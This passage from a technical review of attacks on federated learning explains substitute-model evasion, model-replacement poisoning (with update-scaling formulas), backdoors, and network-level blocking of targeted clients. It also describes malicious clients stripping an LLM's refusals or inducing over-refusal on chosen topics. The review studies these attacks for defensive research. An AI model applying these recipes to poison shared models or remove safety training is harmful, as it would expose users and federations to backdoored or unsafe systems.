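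Kim and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with FedEM in a method called pFedDef. Each client regularly makes new adversarial examples against its current personalised model and uses them to train the shared components. Phones with little computing power can make fewer examples, and more powerful clients with similar data make extra ones to compensate. The next table again shows ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under internal attack.

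| Training | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, undefended | 93% / 0% | 78% / 0% | 61% / 0% |
| FAT | 80% / 30% | 78% / 18% | 61% / 0% |
| FedEM, undefended | 76% / 13% | 81% / 13% | 76% / 26% |
| pFedDef | 66% / 48% | 78% / 35% | 79% / 52% |

The paper's main result is that pFedDef raises accuracy on adversarial inputs by at least 60% relative to FAT, from 30% to 48% on CIFAR-10. But its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 inputs is 14 points lower than FAT's and 27 points lower than that of undefended FedAvg. The better choice therefore depends on how common attacks are. If every error matters equally, undefended FedAvg gives the most correct answers on CIFAR-10 until about 30% of a client's inputs are adversarial. FAT is best between 30% and 44%, and pFedDef is best above that. Few clients will face so many attacks, but a fraud filter might still need pFedDef if missing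 a fraudulent payment costs far more than a false alarm. On CelebA and fake news the choice is easier, because pFedDef matched or beat FAT on both ordinary and adversarial inputs.

Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to greater differences between the clients' models. With pFedDef, the average inter-boundary distance in the attack direction was 32.7, compared with 4.48 for FedEM. But adversarial training is meant to move each model's boundary further from ordinary inputs, and when both distances grow, the difference between them can grow as well. The gradients hardly became less aligned, with a change from 0.78 to 0.85. It seems likely that much of the gain comes from each model being harder to fool, and not from the models being less alike. There may also be a simpler way to get a similar result. FAT clients that continued training on their own data became about as robust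 against internal attacks as pFedDef clients. (pFedDef also softened a label-flipping attack during training.)

Xiong and colleagues report much higher figures for their defence, which combines adversarial training with a filter that splits each image into components and learns to weaken those that attacks exploit. On CIFAR-10, when clients held similar data, one of their two networks kept 80% to 85% accuracy, depending on the attack, and even ordinary FAT kept 78% to 84%. These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Zizzo and colleagues reached 35.6% with the same limit on distortions, and Li and colleagues 39%, when the attacker had the defended model. Even the most robust centrally trained model in Bunzel's comparison reached only 75.28%.

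The most likely explanation is that the attacks were not crafted on the defended model. Xiong and colleagues say the attacker uses a local surrogate model, but they don't make clear whether that model had the same adversarial training as the victim's. If it did not, their figures are comparable to the 77% that Kim and colleagues found for FAT against an outsider. A client that crafts its attacks on the defended model it has just received would probably do far more damage.

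The two defences can still be compared, since both were tested against the same attacks. When clients had similar data, the new filter added only one to two points to FAT's accuracy under attack on that network. When their data differed, FAT's accuracy under attack fell to between 45% and 49%. The filter added about five points to that but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points. On SVHN with different client data, neither defence kept accuracy above 37% under any of the four attacks.

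Differences between clients' data therefore weaken adversarial training more clearly than they weaken the attacks. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) tested extreme cases in which each of ten clients had images from only one or two classes. Giving every client a balanced set of shared images as well improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. This requires some pooled data, which a federation of hospitals or banks may not have.

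*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) keeps the data separate and personalises part of the model instead. Clients start from a large pretrained network and jointly train a small set of additional parameters on adversarial examples, but each client keeps its own final classification layer. In preliminary tests on photographs and traffic signs, keeping this layer separate gave better average accuracy than sharing it, both with and without attacks. The paper considers attackers who know either the victim's complete model or only the public pretrained network. A fellow client falls between the two because it has the shared parameters but not the victim's final layer.

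## What must an attacker have to fool deployed clients at inference?

Experiments on internal evasion usually give the attacker a copy of the model and assume that the distorted input reaches the victim. In a deployed system, the attacker must learn enough about the model to fool it and must get the input to the victim. The distortion has to survive delivery and go unnoticed, and the wrong prediction has to be worth the effort.

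### Can clients read the model they train?

Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, state the usual view that any malicious client can read the model and run white-box attacks, because the server sends the model to the clients. Li and colleagues disagree. To help train Google's Gboard keyboard, a user has to install an app that handles the training and encrypts its messages to the server. The model is on the phone, but the user would have to hack the app or decrypt its traffic to read the parameters. Li and colleagues consider this impractical, though they did not test how hard it is.

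The two views probably fit different systems. Hospitals and banks are likely to train on their own computers, where their engineers can inspect the model. On phones, encryption and packaging stop ordinary users but may not stop a determined attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could buy and take apart. An attacker could make it classify malicious files as safe by adding harmless-looking text copied from its list of trusted software. Raff and colleagues think most companies do not need models hardened against evasion, but they make an exception for models that run on users' own devices, as many federated models do.

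Sometimes the owner publishes the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a model that helps Gmail identify an attachment's file type and choose a malware scanner for it. Google had published the same parameters that Gmail used. By changing 13 bytes of a file, the researchers could make Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, which could lead Gmail to choose the wrong scanner.

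Keeping the parameters secret gives only partial protection. When the researchers attacked a retrained version of Magika through a single substitute model, changing ten bytes worked only 35% of the time, but the success rate rose again when they used more substitutes. Google then deployed a version that scrambles each file with a secret key before passing it to the model. Against this version, even an attacker with large computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This defence would be hard to use in a federation, because every client would need the key to train the model. Anyone able to extract the model from a phone could probably extract the key too.

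### Honest clients with a substitute model

Li and colleagues tested what malicious clients can do if they cannot read the model. These clients train honestly, then pool their data to train a substitute model. They craft adversarial examples on the substitute and use them against the real model. Defences that look for abnormal updates cannot detect these clients, because their updates are normal.

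In the main experiment, the researchers split CIFAR-10 randomly and equally among 100 clients, giving each 500 training images. The server selected ten clients per round. The target was either ResNet50, trained until it reached 90% accuracy on ordinary images, or a much smaller network, trained until it reached 75%. The basic attack was ten-step PGD, which could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The researchers also used ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic set of photographs, where they limited pixel changes to 2 and stopped training at 55% accuracy.

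Their main measure was the transfer rate, which counts only images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the substitute after it. The rate is the share of these images that also fool the target. If 480 of 1,000 test images meet the conditions and 384 of them also fool the target, the transfer rate is 80%, although the attack has demonstrably transferred on only 38% of all test images. The difference matters most when the attackers have little data, because a poor substitute misclassifies many images before any attack, and the transfer rate excludes those.

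The table shows the reported transfer rates for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The improved substitute started from a network already trained on ImageNet and also learned from altered copies of the attackers' images. AutoAttack is a stronger attack that combines several methods. A dash means no figure was reported.

| Malicious clients (of 100) | Basic substitute, PGD | Improved substitute, PGD | AutoAttack |
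|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3% | 36% | – |
| 2 | about 3% | 48% | – |
| 3 | – | – | over 80% |
| 5 | – | 70% | 81% |
| 7 | – | 80% | 85% |
| 20 | 90% | – | – |

The paper's abstract gives 3% of the clients' data as enough for a transfer rate above 80%, a figure for AutoAttack. The introduction's figures of 70% with 5% of clients and 80% with 7% are for PGD. The introduction also puts AutoAttack at 85% with 7% of clients, whereas the results section gives 10% of clients, but this hardly matters because AutoAttack gained little after the first three clients.

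It is less clear what 3% would mean in a larger federation. Here it was three clients with 1,500 images between them. Among a million phones it would be 30,000, but the attackers might need far fewer if the amount of data matters more than the share. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they did test smaller federations, which are closer in size to a group of hospitals. One malicious client out of ten achieved a transfer rate of over 60%, and two achieved 90%.

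The attackers' data also has to resemble the other clients' data. In the main experiment, each client had a random sample of the same set of images, whereas a real hospital sees its own mix of patients. Substitute models did worse when trained on similar images that the target had not seen in training, and CIFAR-100 images were a poor replacement.

An outsider could instead query the deployed model and train a substitute on its outputs. This worked slightly better than the basic substitute, but matching a single client's data took 500 queries, which a provider might charge for or notice. Malicious clients could do better without any queries by splitting their pooled data and training the substitute by federated learning. With enough clients, the transfer rate then reached 99%.

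### Are federated models harder to fool?

Li and colleagues conclude that federated models resist transfer better than centrally trained models of equal accuracy. Their transfer rates support this only if the attacker's substitute was also trained centrally:

| Substitute and target | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central substitute, federated target | 72% | 57% | 54% |
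| Central substitute, central target | 91% | 68% | 83% |
| Federated substitute, federated target | 99.8% | 76% | 96% |
| Federated substitute, central target | 98% | 72% | 87% |

When the substitute is federated, the federated target is easier to fool in all three cases. Attacks seem to transfer best between models trained in the same way, as Li and colleagues note. A malicious client knows that the target is federated and can train its substitute the same way, so federated training's apparent advantage offers little protection against insiders.

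The white-box results are more favourable to federated learning, but not consistently. On ImageNet200, at equal ordinary accuracy, the federated model kept 13% accuracy under attack and the central model kept 4%. On CIFAR-10, both ResNet50 models fell to almost zero. To make the ordinary accuracies equal, the researchers had to stop the central model's training early, which nobody would do in practice. After full adversarial training, the central ResNet50 was more robust on CIFAR-10, with 46% against 39%, but the federated model stayed ahead on ImageNet200, with 41% against 33%.

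Li and colleagues attribute the extra resistance to the way federated learning spreads data over many clients and averages their updates. Transfer rates fell when they divided the data among more clients (rank correlation −0.63 for ResNet50 and −0.83 for the small network) and when the server averaged more clients per round (correlations between −0.71 and −0.83). Limiting each client to fewer classes had a similar effect, but two other ways of making the data uneven had no detectable effect on the small network.

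All of these tests used centrally trained substitutes, so they may show only that spreading the data and averaging more updates make the target less like the substitute. The researchers would have to repeat the tests with federated substitutes to show that the target itself becomes harder to fool.

Their theory does not settle this either. One theorem guarantees a minimum alignment between the gradients of the substitute and the target, and this minimum falls as the clients' data become more different. But the actual alignment could still stay high, and the proof assumes a model far simpler than a neural network. Averaging more clients per round also raises the guaranteed minimum, which would suggest more transfer, but transfer fell in the experiments.

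For averaging they rely on a second theorem, which says that the expected error of n averaged models on adversarial examples is

shared error + (variation between models) / n

If the shared error is 0.3 and the variation is 0.2, one model has an expected error of 0.5 and the average of ten models has 0.32. Averaging more models cannot bring the error below 0.3. This reasoning holds for averaging the predictions of independently trained models. But FedAvg averages parameters, which for a neural network is not the same as averaging predictions, and its clients are not independent because they start each round from the same global model.

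### Getting the input to the victim

Even a perfect copy of the model is of little use to an attacker who cannot reach the victim. Victims are easy to reach by email. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that the security company Barracuda had found more than a million phishing emails since April with hidden text meant to mislead filters.

A malicious member of a federation would have to break into another member hospital's network to alter a scan there. Raff and colleagues point out that changing the patient's record would then be much easier and could have the same effect without attacking the model.

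Gboard is hard to attack for a similar reason. Its input is whatever the user types, and an attacker can't type on someone else's phone. This lack of access to the input may protect Gboard users from evasion better than the encryption does.

In network intrusion detection, attackers supply the input themselves, because the model inspects their traffic, but they have difficulty finding out what will fool it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot normally query these detectors and that the features of network traffic depend on one another. For example, an attacker who sends more packets usually also changes the total data sent and the length of the connection.

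The model may also be only one of several obstacles. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as large numbers of test queries. The system also delays its responses, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference. A client with a perfect copy of one layer's model would still have to get past the other layers.

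### Surviving delivery without being noticed

Websites often compress uploaded images, which can erase a small distortion. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, used four attacks to make a classifier mistake cats for dogs, then saved the images as JPEGs. Depending on the attack, only 1.3% to 18.7% of the images passed a strict test, in which an image failed if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by 0.05. With the researchers' own attack, confidence fell by less than 0.3 for 89% of images. That attack stopped as soon as confidence passed 0.5, so an attacker who expected compression could continue until confidence was further above 0.5.

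Software can also look for traces of the attack. In the same study, a detector recognised one of the older attacks almost perfectly but did no better than chance against the new one.

An attacker who distorts an email attachment must keep the file working. Nasr and colleagues changed only bytes that do not affect what a file does. To get a malicious file past Gmail's other checks, they also had to alter it in ways that could stop some recipients from opening it. But no person reads the bytes of a file, so an attacker has little reason to change only 13 of them. The same is true of hidden text in emails, which the filter reads but the recipient never sees. The small fixed limits on distortion in most experiments are useful for comparing models, but they don't describe what an attacker can do with spam and malware.

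### What a wrong prediction is worth

Spam can be profitable even if it rarely works. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a million phishing emails, and hidden text reduces this to 95%. The number delivered rises from 10,000 to 50,000. If one recipient in a thousand falls for it, the attacker gains 40 more victims for almost no extra work.

An attack that makes a model misread a scan can seriously harm a patient but usually earns the attacker nothing. Raff and colleagues suggest that this is why hospitals do not yet seem to suffer such attacks and mostly face ransomware instead. Attackers gain more from a single wrong prediction when it releases money. In one of their cases, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

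The cost of an error also determines whether a defence is worthwhile. In their model, A is the accuracy of the ordinary model, p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z is the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when z < A·p. With 95% accuracy and 1% adversarial inputs, it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points. But if an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, their cost equation allows a loss of almost 48 points. (These figures ignore the cost of training the robust model.)

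### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, not gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in the training data.

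The researchers examined 100 phishing pages more closely and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused these pages, lists the tricks they identified, including changes to the style of the company's name (25 cases) and stretched logos (11 cases). An attacker needs no knowledge of the model to use either trick.

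This evidence would miss a very successful gradient attack. The company provided pages that its detector was unsure about, but such an attack would make the detector confident that a page was safe. The attackers' intentions also have to be guessed, since a stretched logo may just be bad design. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim.

The number of queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and for a criminal the faster method might well take less effort overall.

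Attackers can hide text in malicious emails without access to the filter, because they can guess what it checks. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes widespread use of this technique. One English phishing email contained invisible French words, which confused Microsoft's language detection. Barracuda's count shows that the technique was still common in 2026. Nasr and colleagues, who built a gradient attack on a real product, know of very few cases of criminals doing the same.

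Substitute models do work outside the laboratory, however. Raff and colleagues describe how someone copied Proofpoint's spam filter, using information the product added to emails, then evaded the original. They considered the risk low because the rest of the detection system still worked.

None of these reports describes an attack on a federated model. A jointly trained spam filter, like the one in Kim and colleagues' example, would be an obvious target, but spammers already reach many organisations without joining a federation, by using hidden text that gets past several filters.

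## How does one client's poisoned update reach every client?

The server sends the poisoned model to the victims as a normal part of federated learning, so a poisoning attacker doesn't have to reach them directly, whereas an evasion attacker has to get a distorted input to each victim.

### The path from one client to the rest

The server and the other clients spread a poisoned update by following the normal training procedure. Suppose an attacker controls one phone in a federation that trains a keyboard model. The attacker changes the phone's training data or replaces its update with a false one, and can switch the phone off once it has sent the update. The server averages the update into the global model, and the clients in the next round start training from the result. After the company releases the model, every phone that installs it uses it for predictions.

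The server may not be able to see the poisoned update. A single client's update can leak private data, so federated systems can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this also protects attackers, because the server cannot detect an unusual update or trace it to a client.

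In one hypothetical example, an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. An evasion attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, and people could see the changes. After a successful poisoning attack, the unaltered billboards would fool every car that uses the model.

### What averaging does to a poisoned update

Averaging weakens a poisoned update, sometimes so much that it has no effect on predictions. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data share the toy classifier with w = (1, −1). The attacker controls client 1 and wants to change the parameters to (−1, 1), which would reverse every label. This requires moving the global model by (−2, 2). For simplicity, the other nine clients send no change.

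If client 1 sends the update (−2, 2), its weight of 0.1 shrinks this to (−0.2, 0.2), and the global model becomes (0.8, −0.8). The input (3, 2) now scores 0.8 instead of 1. Every score shrinks by a fifth but keeps its sign, so no label flips, and none of the ten clients that receive the altered model is affected.

If client 1 sends (−20, 20) instead, the average change is (−2, 2) and the global model becomes (−1, 1). The input (3, 2) scores −1, and every client now gives the wrong label for every input.

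Inflating the update is the simplest way to overcome averaging, but a client can also lie about how much data it has. FedAvg gives clients with more data a larger weight, and the server normally has to rely on the amounts they report. If each honest client has 100 examples and client 1 claims to have 8,100, its weight rises to 0.9. The original update of (−2, 2) then produces a global model of (−0.8, 0.8), which also flips every label. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, gives all clients equal weight to rule this out.

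The attacker can also spread the attack over several rounds. Suppose client 1 takes part in every round and always sends the difference between (−1, 1) and the current global model. Each round then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the labels flip in the seventh round. This assumes that honest clients keep sending zero. In practice, their training would push the global model back as it got worse on their data, so the attack would take longer or fail.

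### The general formula

The toy attack generalises easily. Let w be the current global model, X the model the attacker wants, α the compromised client's weight and Δ its update. Let H be the weighted sum of all the honest clients' updates. The next global model is

w + αΔ + H

To make this equal to X, the attacker needs

Δ = (X − w)/α − H/α

The attacker doesn't know H, because the honest clients are training at the same time. But if H is close to zero, the last term drops out:

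Δ ≈ (X − w)/α

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In the toy case, dividing X − w = (−2, 2) by α = 0.1 gives (−20, 20).

If H is not zero, an attacker who uses the shorter formula gets X + H instead of X. For example, if the nine honest clients each send (0.5, −0.5), H is (0.45, −0.45) and the global model becomes (−0.55, 0.55), which still flips the labels. If they each send (2, −2), the global model becomes (0.8, −0.8) and the attack fails.

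Honest updates can cancel out even if each one is large. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this happens as the model converges, because each update then mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. Early in training, all clients' updates still move the model toward the same common patterns, so they are large and don't cancel.

The compromised client's weight also depends on how far the server moves the global model towards the clients' average in each round. In one of the paper's experiments, ten clients took part in each round, and the server moved the model only a tenth of the way. Each client's weight was therefore 0.01, and the attacker had to multiply the update by 100 to replace the global model completely. A smaller factor still worked well in the paper's tests.

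### Wrong answers everywhere, or only with a trigger

Reversing every label is an extreme form of untargeted poisoning. It harms every client on ordinary inputs, but anyone who tests the model before release will see its accuracy collapse. A backdoor attacker instead wants a model X that behaves normally until the trigger appears.

The toy classifier can carry a backdoor if each input has a third coordinate that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The honest model is (1, −1, 0), and the attacker replaces it with (1, −1, −10). The ordinary input (3, 2, 0) still scores 1, so it stays in class A. With the trigger it becomes (3, 2, 1), which scores −9 and is assigned to class B. All ten clients now have the backdoor, but their accuracy on ordinary inputs is unchanged.

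Honest clients may do nothing to counter such a change. In the toy model, training changes each parameter in proportion to the matching coordinate of the input. If no honest client has an example with the trigger, the third coordinate is always 0 in their data, so their updates to the third parameter are exactly zero, even if the rest of the model is far from converged. Something similar happened in a word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked. About 94% of its parameters represented particular words, and of these, each client changed only the ones for words in its own data.

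Which clients get wrong answers then depends on whose inputs contain the trigger. If the trigger is artificial, such as a special pattern of pixels, someone has to add it to the input at inference, so the attacker has to reach each victim, just as an evasion attacker does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore consider pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples, because adversarial examples cause the same error without any poisoning. That seems too harsh, since a single pixel pattern can work on any image and on every client's copy of the model, whereas an evasion attacker usually needs a new distortion for each image.

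If the trigger occurs naturally, such as a car's colour, the attacker doesn't need access to any client's inputs. An attacker who wants to control when the model fails can instead choose an object that only they own, such as an unusual hat, and wear it in front of the camera.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model poisoning in 2018 and tested it on two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoors made the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training images with these features.

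In the word-prediction experiment, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and 100 of them took part in each round. The backdoor made the model complete a particular phrase with a word the attacker chose, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An attacker could use such a backdoor to advertise a brand to everyone whose keyboard uses the model.

In both tasks, one compromised client in one round was enough to backdoor the global model. Immediately afterwards, the model gave the attacker's answer almost 100% of the time when the trigger was present, though this rate later fell. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Poisoning the client's data without inflating its update did not introduce the backdoor in a single round. The attacker could also insert ten word-prediction backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%.

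The researchers also tested attackers who controlled several clients and attacked repeatedly over 100 rounds. The table shows what share of clients these attackers needed to control to get similar results.

| Task | Model replacement | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1% | 20% |
| Word prediction, 50% average success | 0.01% (8 clients) | 2.5% (about 2,080 clients) |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. Its introduction gives 400 clients, which would be 0.5%. Even so, data poisoning needed about 50 times as many clients as model replacement.

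The "almost 100%" figure for the image backdoors comes from a narrow test. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars, and the researchers tested each backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photos. The test shows that the backdoor worked on photos the attacker had not trained on, but not that it would work on nearly every green car.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) studied a single compromised client among 10 or 100. They used census records and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. In the main experiment, the attacker wanted the global model to classify one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. With ten clients, all taking part in every round, the attacker multiplied the malicious update by ten.

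The model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker reached 63% in the second round, 93% in the third and 99% in the fourth. The model still learned to classify other images well. The attacker did slightly better by estimating H on the assumption that the honest clients would send much the same updates as in the previous round. Confidence then reached 82% in the second round.

Data poisoning failed here. The researchers added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the compromised client's data, but the global model still classified the sandal correctly. They note that about 50 poisoned examples can be enough when a model is trained centrally.

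The sandal attack had a high success rate but would affect few clients, because it targeted a single picture that most of them would never see.

Bhagoji and colleagues said that Bagdasaryan's attack, which replaces the whole model, doesn't work before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that Bhagoji's attack requires the compromised client to take part in every round and fails on large networks. Which objection matters more depends on the federation, because a hospital may well take part in every round, while a phone may take part only once.

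Both attacks rely on the server accepting inflated updates. When Dao and colleagues had 10% of clients attempt model replacement in a single round on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 99.4% of the time with plain averaging, but never when the server limited the size of updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes model replacement as less realistic than poisoning the model gradually over several rounds.

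### Language models that stop refusing

Gradual poisoning works well on large language models. In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a language model on examples of requests and suitable answers. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), they usually leave the original model unchanged and train only a small add-on called a LoRA module. Only this module passes between the clients and the server. In one of the experiments below, the module had 3.4 million parameters, about 0.04% of the number in the original model.

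Instruction tuning can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, were the first to study how malicious clients could undermine this. They trained Llama2-7B with ten clients, three of them malicious. Each client had 500 examples, and three randomly chosen clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, while the malicious ones trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The malicious clients followed the normal training procedure and did not scale up their updates.

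*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama3.1-8B, and as few as two malicious clients out of ten. Both teams then gave the model a standard set of harmful requests and used an automatic judge to decide which answers were safe. The table shows the share judged safe. The two figures under attack are for different sources of malicious training data.

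| Experiment | Honest clients' data | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 3 of 10 malicious | LMSYS-Chat | 66% | 26% or 11% |
| Ye and colleagues, 3 of 10 malicious | WildChat | 43% | 12% or 6% |
| Tao and colleagues, 2 of 10 malicious | LMSYS-Chat | 76% | 21% or 16% |
| Tao and colleagues, 2 of 10 malicious | WildChat | 53–54% | 11% or 7% |

These models were not very safe to begin with, but the attack removed most of the safety they had. Their helpfulness scores on ordinary requests changed by less than half a point on a scale of 1 to 10, and one score rose. Adding more malicious clients made less difference than the first two. In one of Tao and colleagues' series, the share of safe answers fell from 76% to 21% with two malicious clients and to 8% with five. The attack worked just as well when Ye and colleagues increased the federation to 50 and then 100 clients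 while keeping 30% of them malicious. Both teams also found defences that restored most of the lost safety.

One likely reason averaging did not protect these models is that the malicious clients had a lot of weight. The server averaged updates from three equally weighted clients per round, so each malicious client it selected made up a third of the average. At least one malicious client took part in about 71% of rounds when three of the ten clients were malicious, and in 53% when two were.

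The other is that the honest clients probably did little to counter the attack. Ye and colleagues point out that honest and malicious clients train the model towards similar goals, since both teach it to answer requests directly and in detail. They use this similarity to explain why the server has trouble telling the updates apart. It would also explain why the honest updates don't cancel the malicious ones, much as honest clients in the toy example never correct the third parameter.

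This attack doesn't fit either category of poisoning well. Like a backdoor, it leaves ordinary answers intact, but its "trigger" is a harmful request, which any user can make. Most users of the poisoned model would notice nothing, but a few would get instructions it should have refused to give, and the people harmed might not be users.

### Language models that refuse too much

Malicious clients can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tried to make Llama2-7B refuse requests about men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. Ten clients took part in each of 30 rounds. With one malicious client, the shared model refused an average of 59% of requests about the targeted topic when the client only poisoned its data, and 66% when it also changed its training objective. The model refused fewer than 10% of requests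 about other topics, and its helpfulness and safety scores hardly changed.

The malicious client's weight was only 0.1, the same as in the sandal experiment, where data poisoning had no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that honest clients in that experiment had thousands of correctly labelled sandals and sneakers, whereas those in a chatbot federation may have few conversations about the targeted topic.

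Al Mamun and colleagues offer another reason: the model already knows how to refuse, so the attacker only has to make it do so more often. They measure how much the model's outputs have to change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Raising the probability of a refusal from p to q requires a divergence of at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

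If the model already refuses 5% of requests about a topic, raising this to 60% requires a divergence of at least 1.1. For a kind of answer that the model gives only 0.1% of the time, reaching 60% requires a divergence of at least 3.5. The formula applies to the model's outputs, not its parameters, so a smaller divergence does not guarantee that a smaller update is enough. But an attacker can probably strengthen an existing behavior more easily than introduce a new one.

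Untargeted poisoning of language models has a broader effect because it degrades the model for anyone who uses it, whatever they ask. *FedLNS* (2026) reports an experiment in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 28% when 40% of clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging.

Trigger-based backdoors also work on language models, although *FedGraph* (2026) calls their effect on federated fine-tuning underexplored. The attacker may not have to control a client. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that backdoors worked more than 85% of the time when poisoned data made up less than 10% of the training data and was spread across honest clients. These clients follow the training procedure correctly and unknowingly send poisoned updates.

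## Does a poisoned global model harm all clients equally?

The server sends every client the same poisoned model, but a client gets wrong answers only on inputs that the poisoning affects, and some clients have far more of these than others.

### The same model, different losses

Suppose a model sorts inputs into ten classes and never makes a mistake. An attack then makes it fail on every input from one class, without affecting the other nine. A client that sees all ten classes equally often now gets 10% of its predictions wrong. A client with 80% of its inputs in the attacked class gets 80% wrong, and a client that never sees that class still gets none wrong.

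More generally, let pₖ(c) be the share of client k's inputs that belong to class c, and d(c) the drop in the model's accuracy on that class. Client k's accuracy then drops by

Σ pₖ(c) · d(c), summed over all classes c

The average over clients hides these differences. Suppose the class makes up 80% of client 1's inputs and 20% of client 2's, and eight other clients never see it. The average accuracy loss is (80 + 20)/10 = 10 points, the same as if the class made up 10% of every client's inputs.

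With a backdoor, the share of a client's inputs that contain the trigger matters in the same way.

### Backdoors for rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) designed backdoors for inputs that hardly any client has. They call these inputs edge cases and define them as having a probability above zero but no higher than some small limit p. For example, they trained models to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, to read handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and to classify positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

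"Attack of the Tails" predicts that such backdoors will rarely cause errors and will affect few users, but that the harm will fall disproportionately on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting. If an archive used the paper's backdoored digit model to transcribe Swedish church records, the model could misread nearly every 7, while a bank using it to read modern cheques might never notice a problem.

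Rare inputs also suit the attacker because few honest clients have the data to correct the error. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients none, half or 90% of the edge-case examples, with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients had more of these examples, though it was still fairly strong when they had half. The people a rare-input backdoor would harm are therefore often the ones whose data could prevent it, so they are safest if they take part in training.

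A theorem in the paper is consistent with this. For the kind of backdoor it describes, the attacker has to change the parameters more if the network represents the chosen inputs similarly to ordinary ones.

Defences can harm the same small groups. Krum, an aggregation rule, keeps only the update most similar to the others. In one experiment, the attacker and ten honest clients had pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another, 90 clients had similar photos, but one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker out but also rejected this client, so the global model did badly on WOW planes.

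Wang and colleagues measured the unfairness by dividing the lowest client accuracy by the highest. If the worst-served client has 45% accuracy and the best-served has 90%, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio was lower with Krum than with no defence, but without a defence the attacker could insert the backdoor. Because the ratio depends on only two clients, it does not show how many others are badly served.

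### Attacks aimed at a group

An attacker can also make the model fail for a chosen group by keeping the group's updates out of training. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers who control part of the network, such as a router, and can block messages to the server. A government might do this to make a keyboard model worse at a minority language.

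The messages are normally encrypted, so the attacker can see who sends an update but not what is in it. To find the clients that matter most for a class, the attacker does the following:

1. Join the federation as a client, to receive each new global model.
2. After each round, measure how much the model's loss on the target class has fallen, and credit that amount to every client that took part.
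3. Average each client's credits over its rounds, and block the clients with the highest averages from then on.

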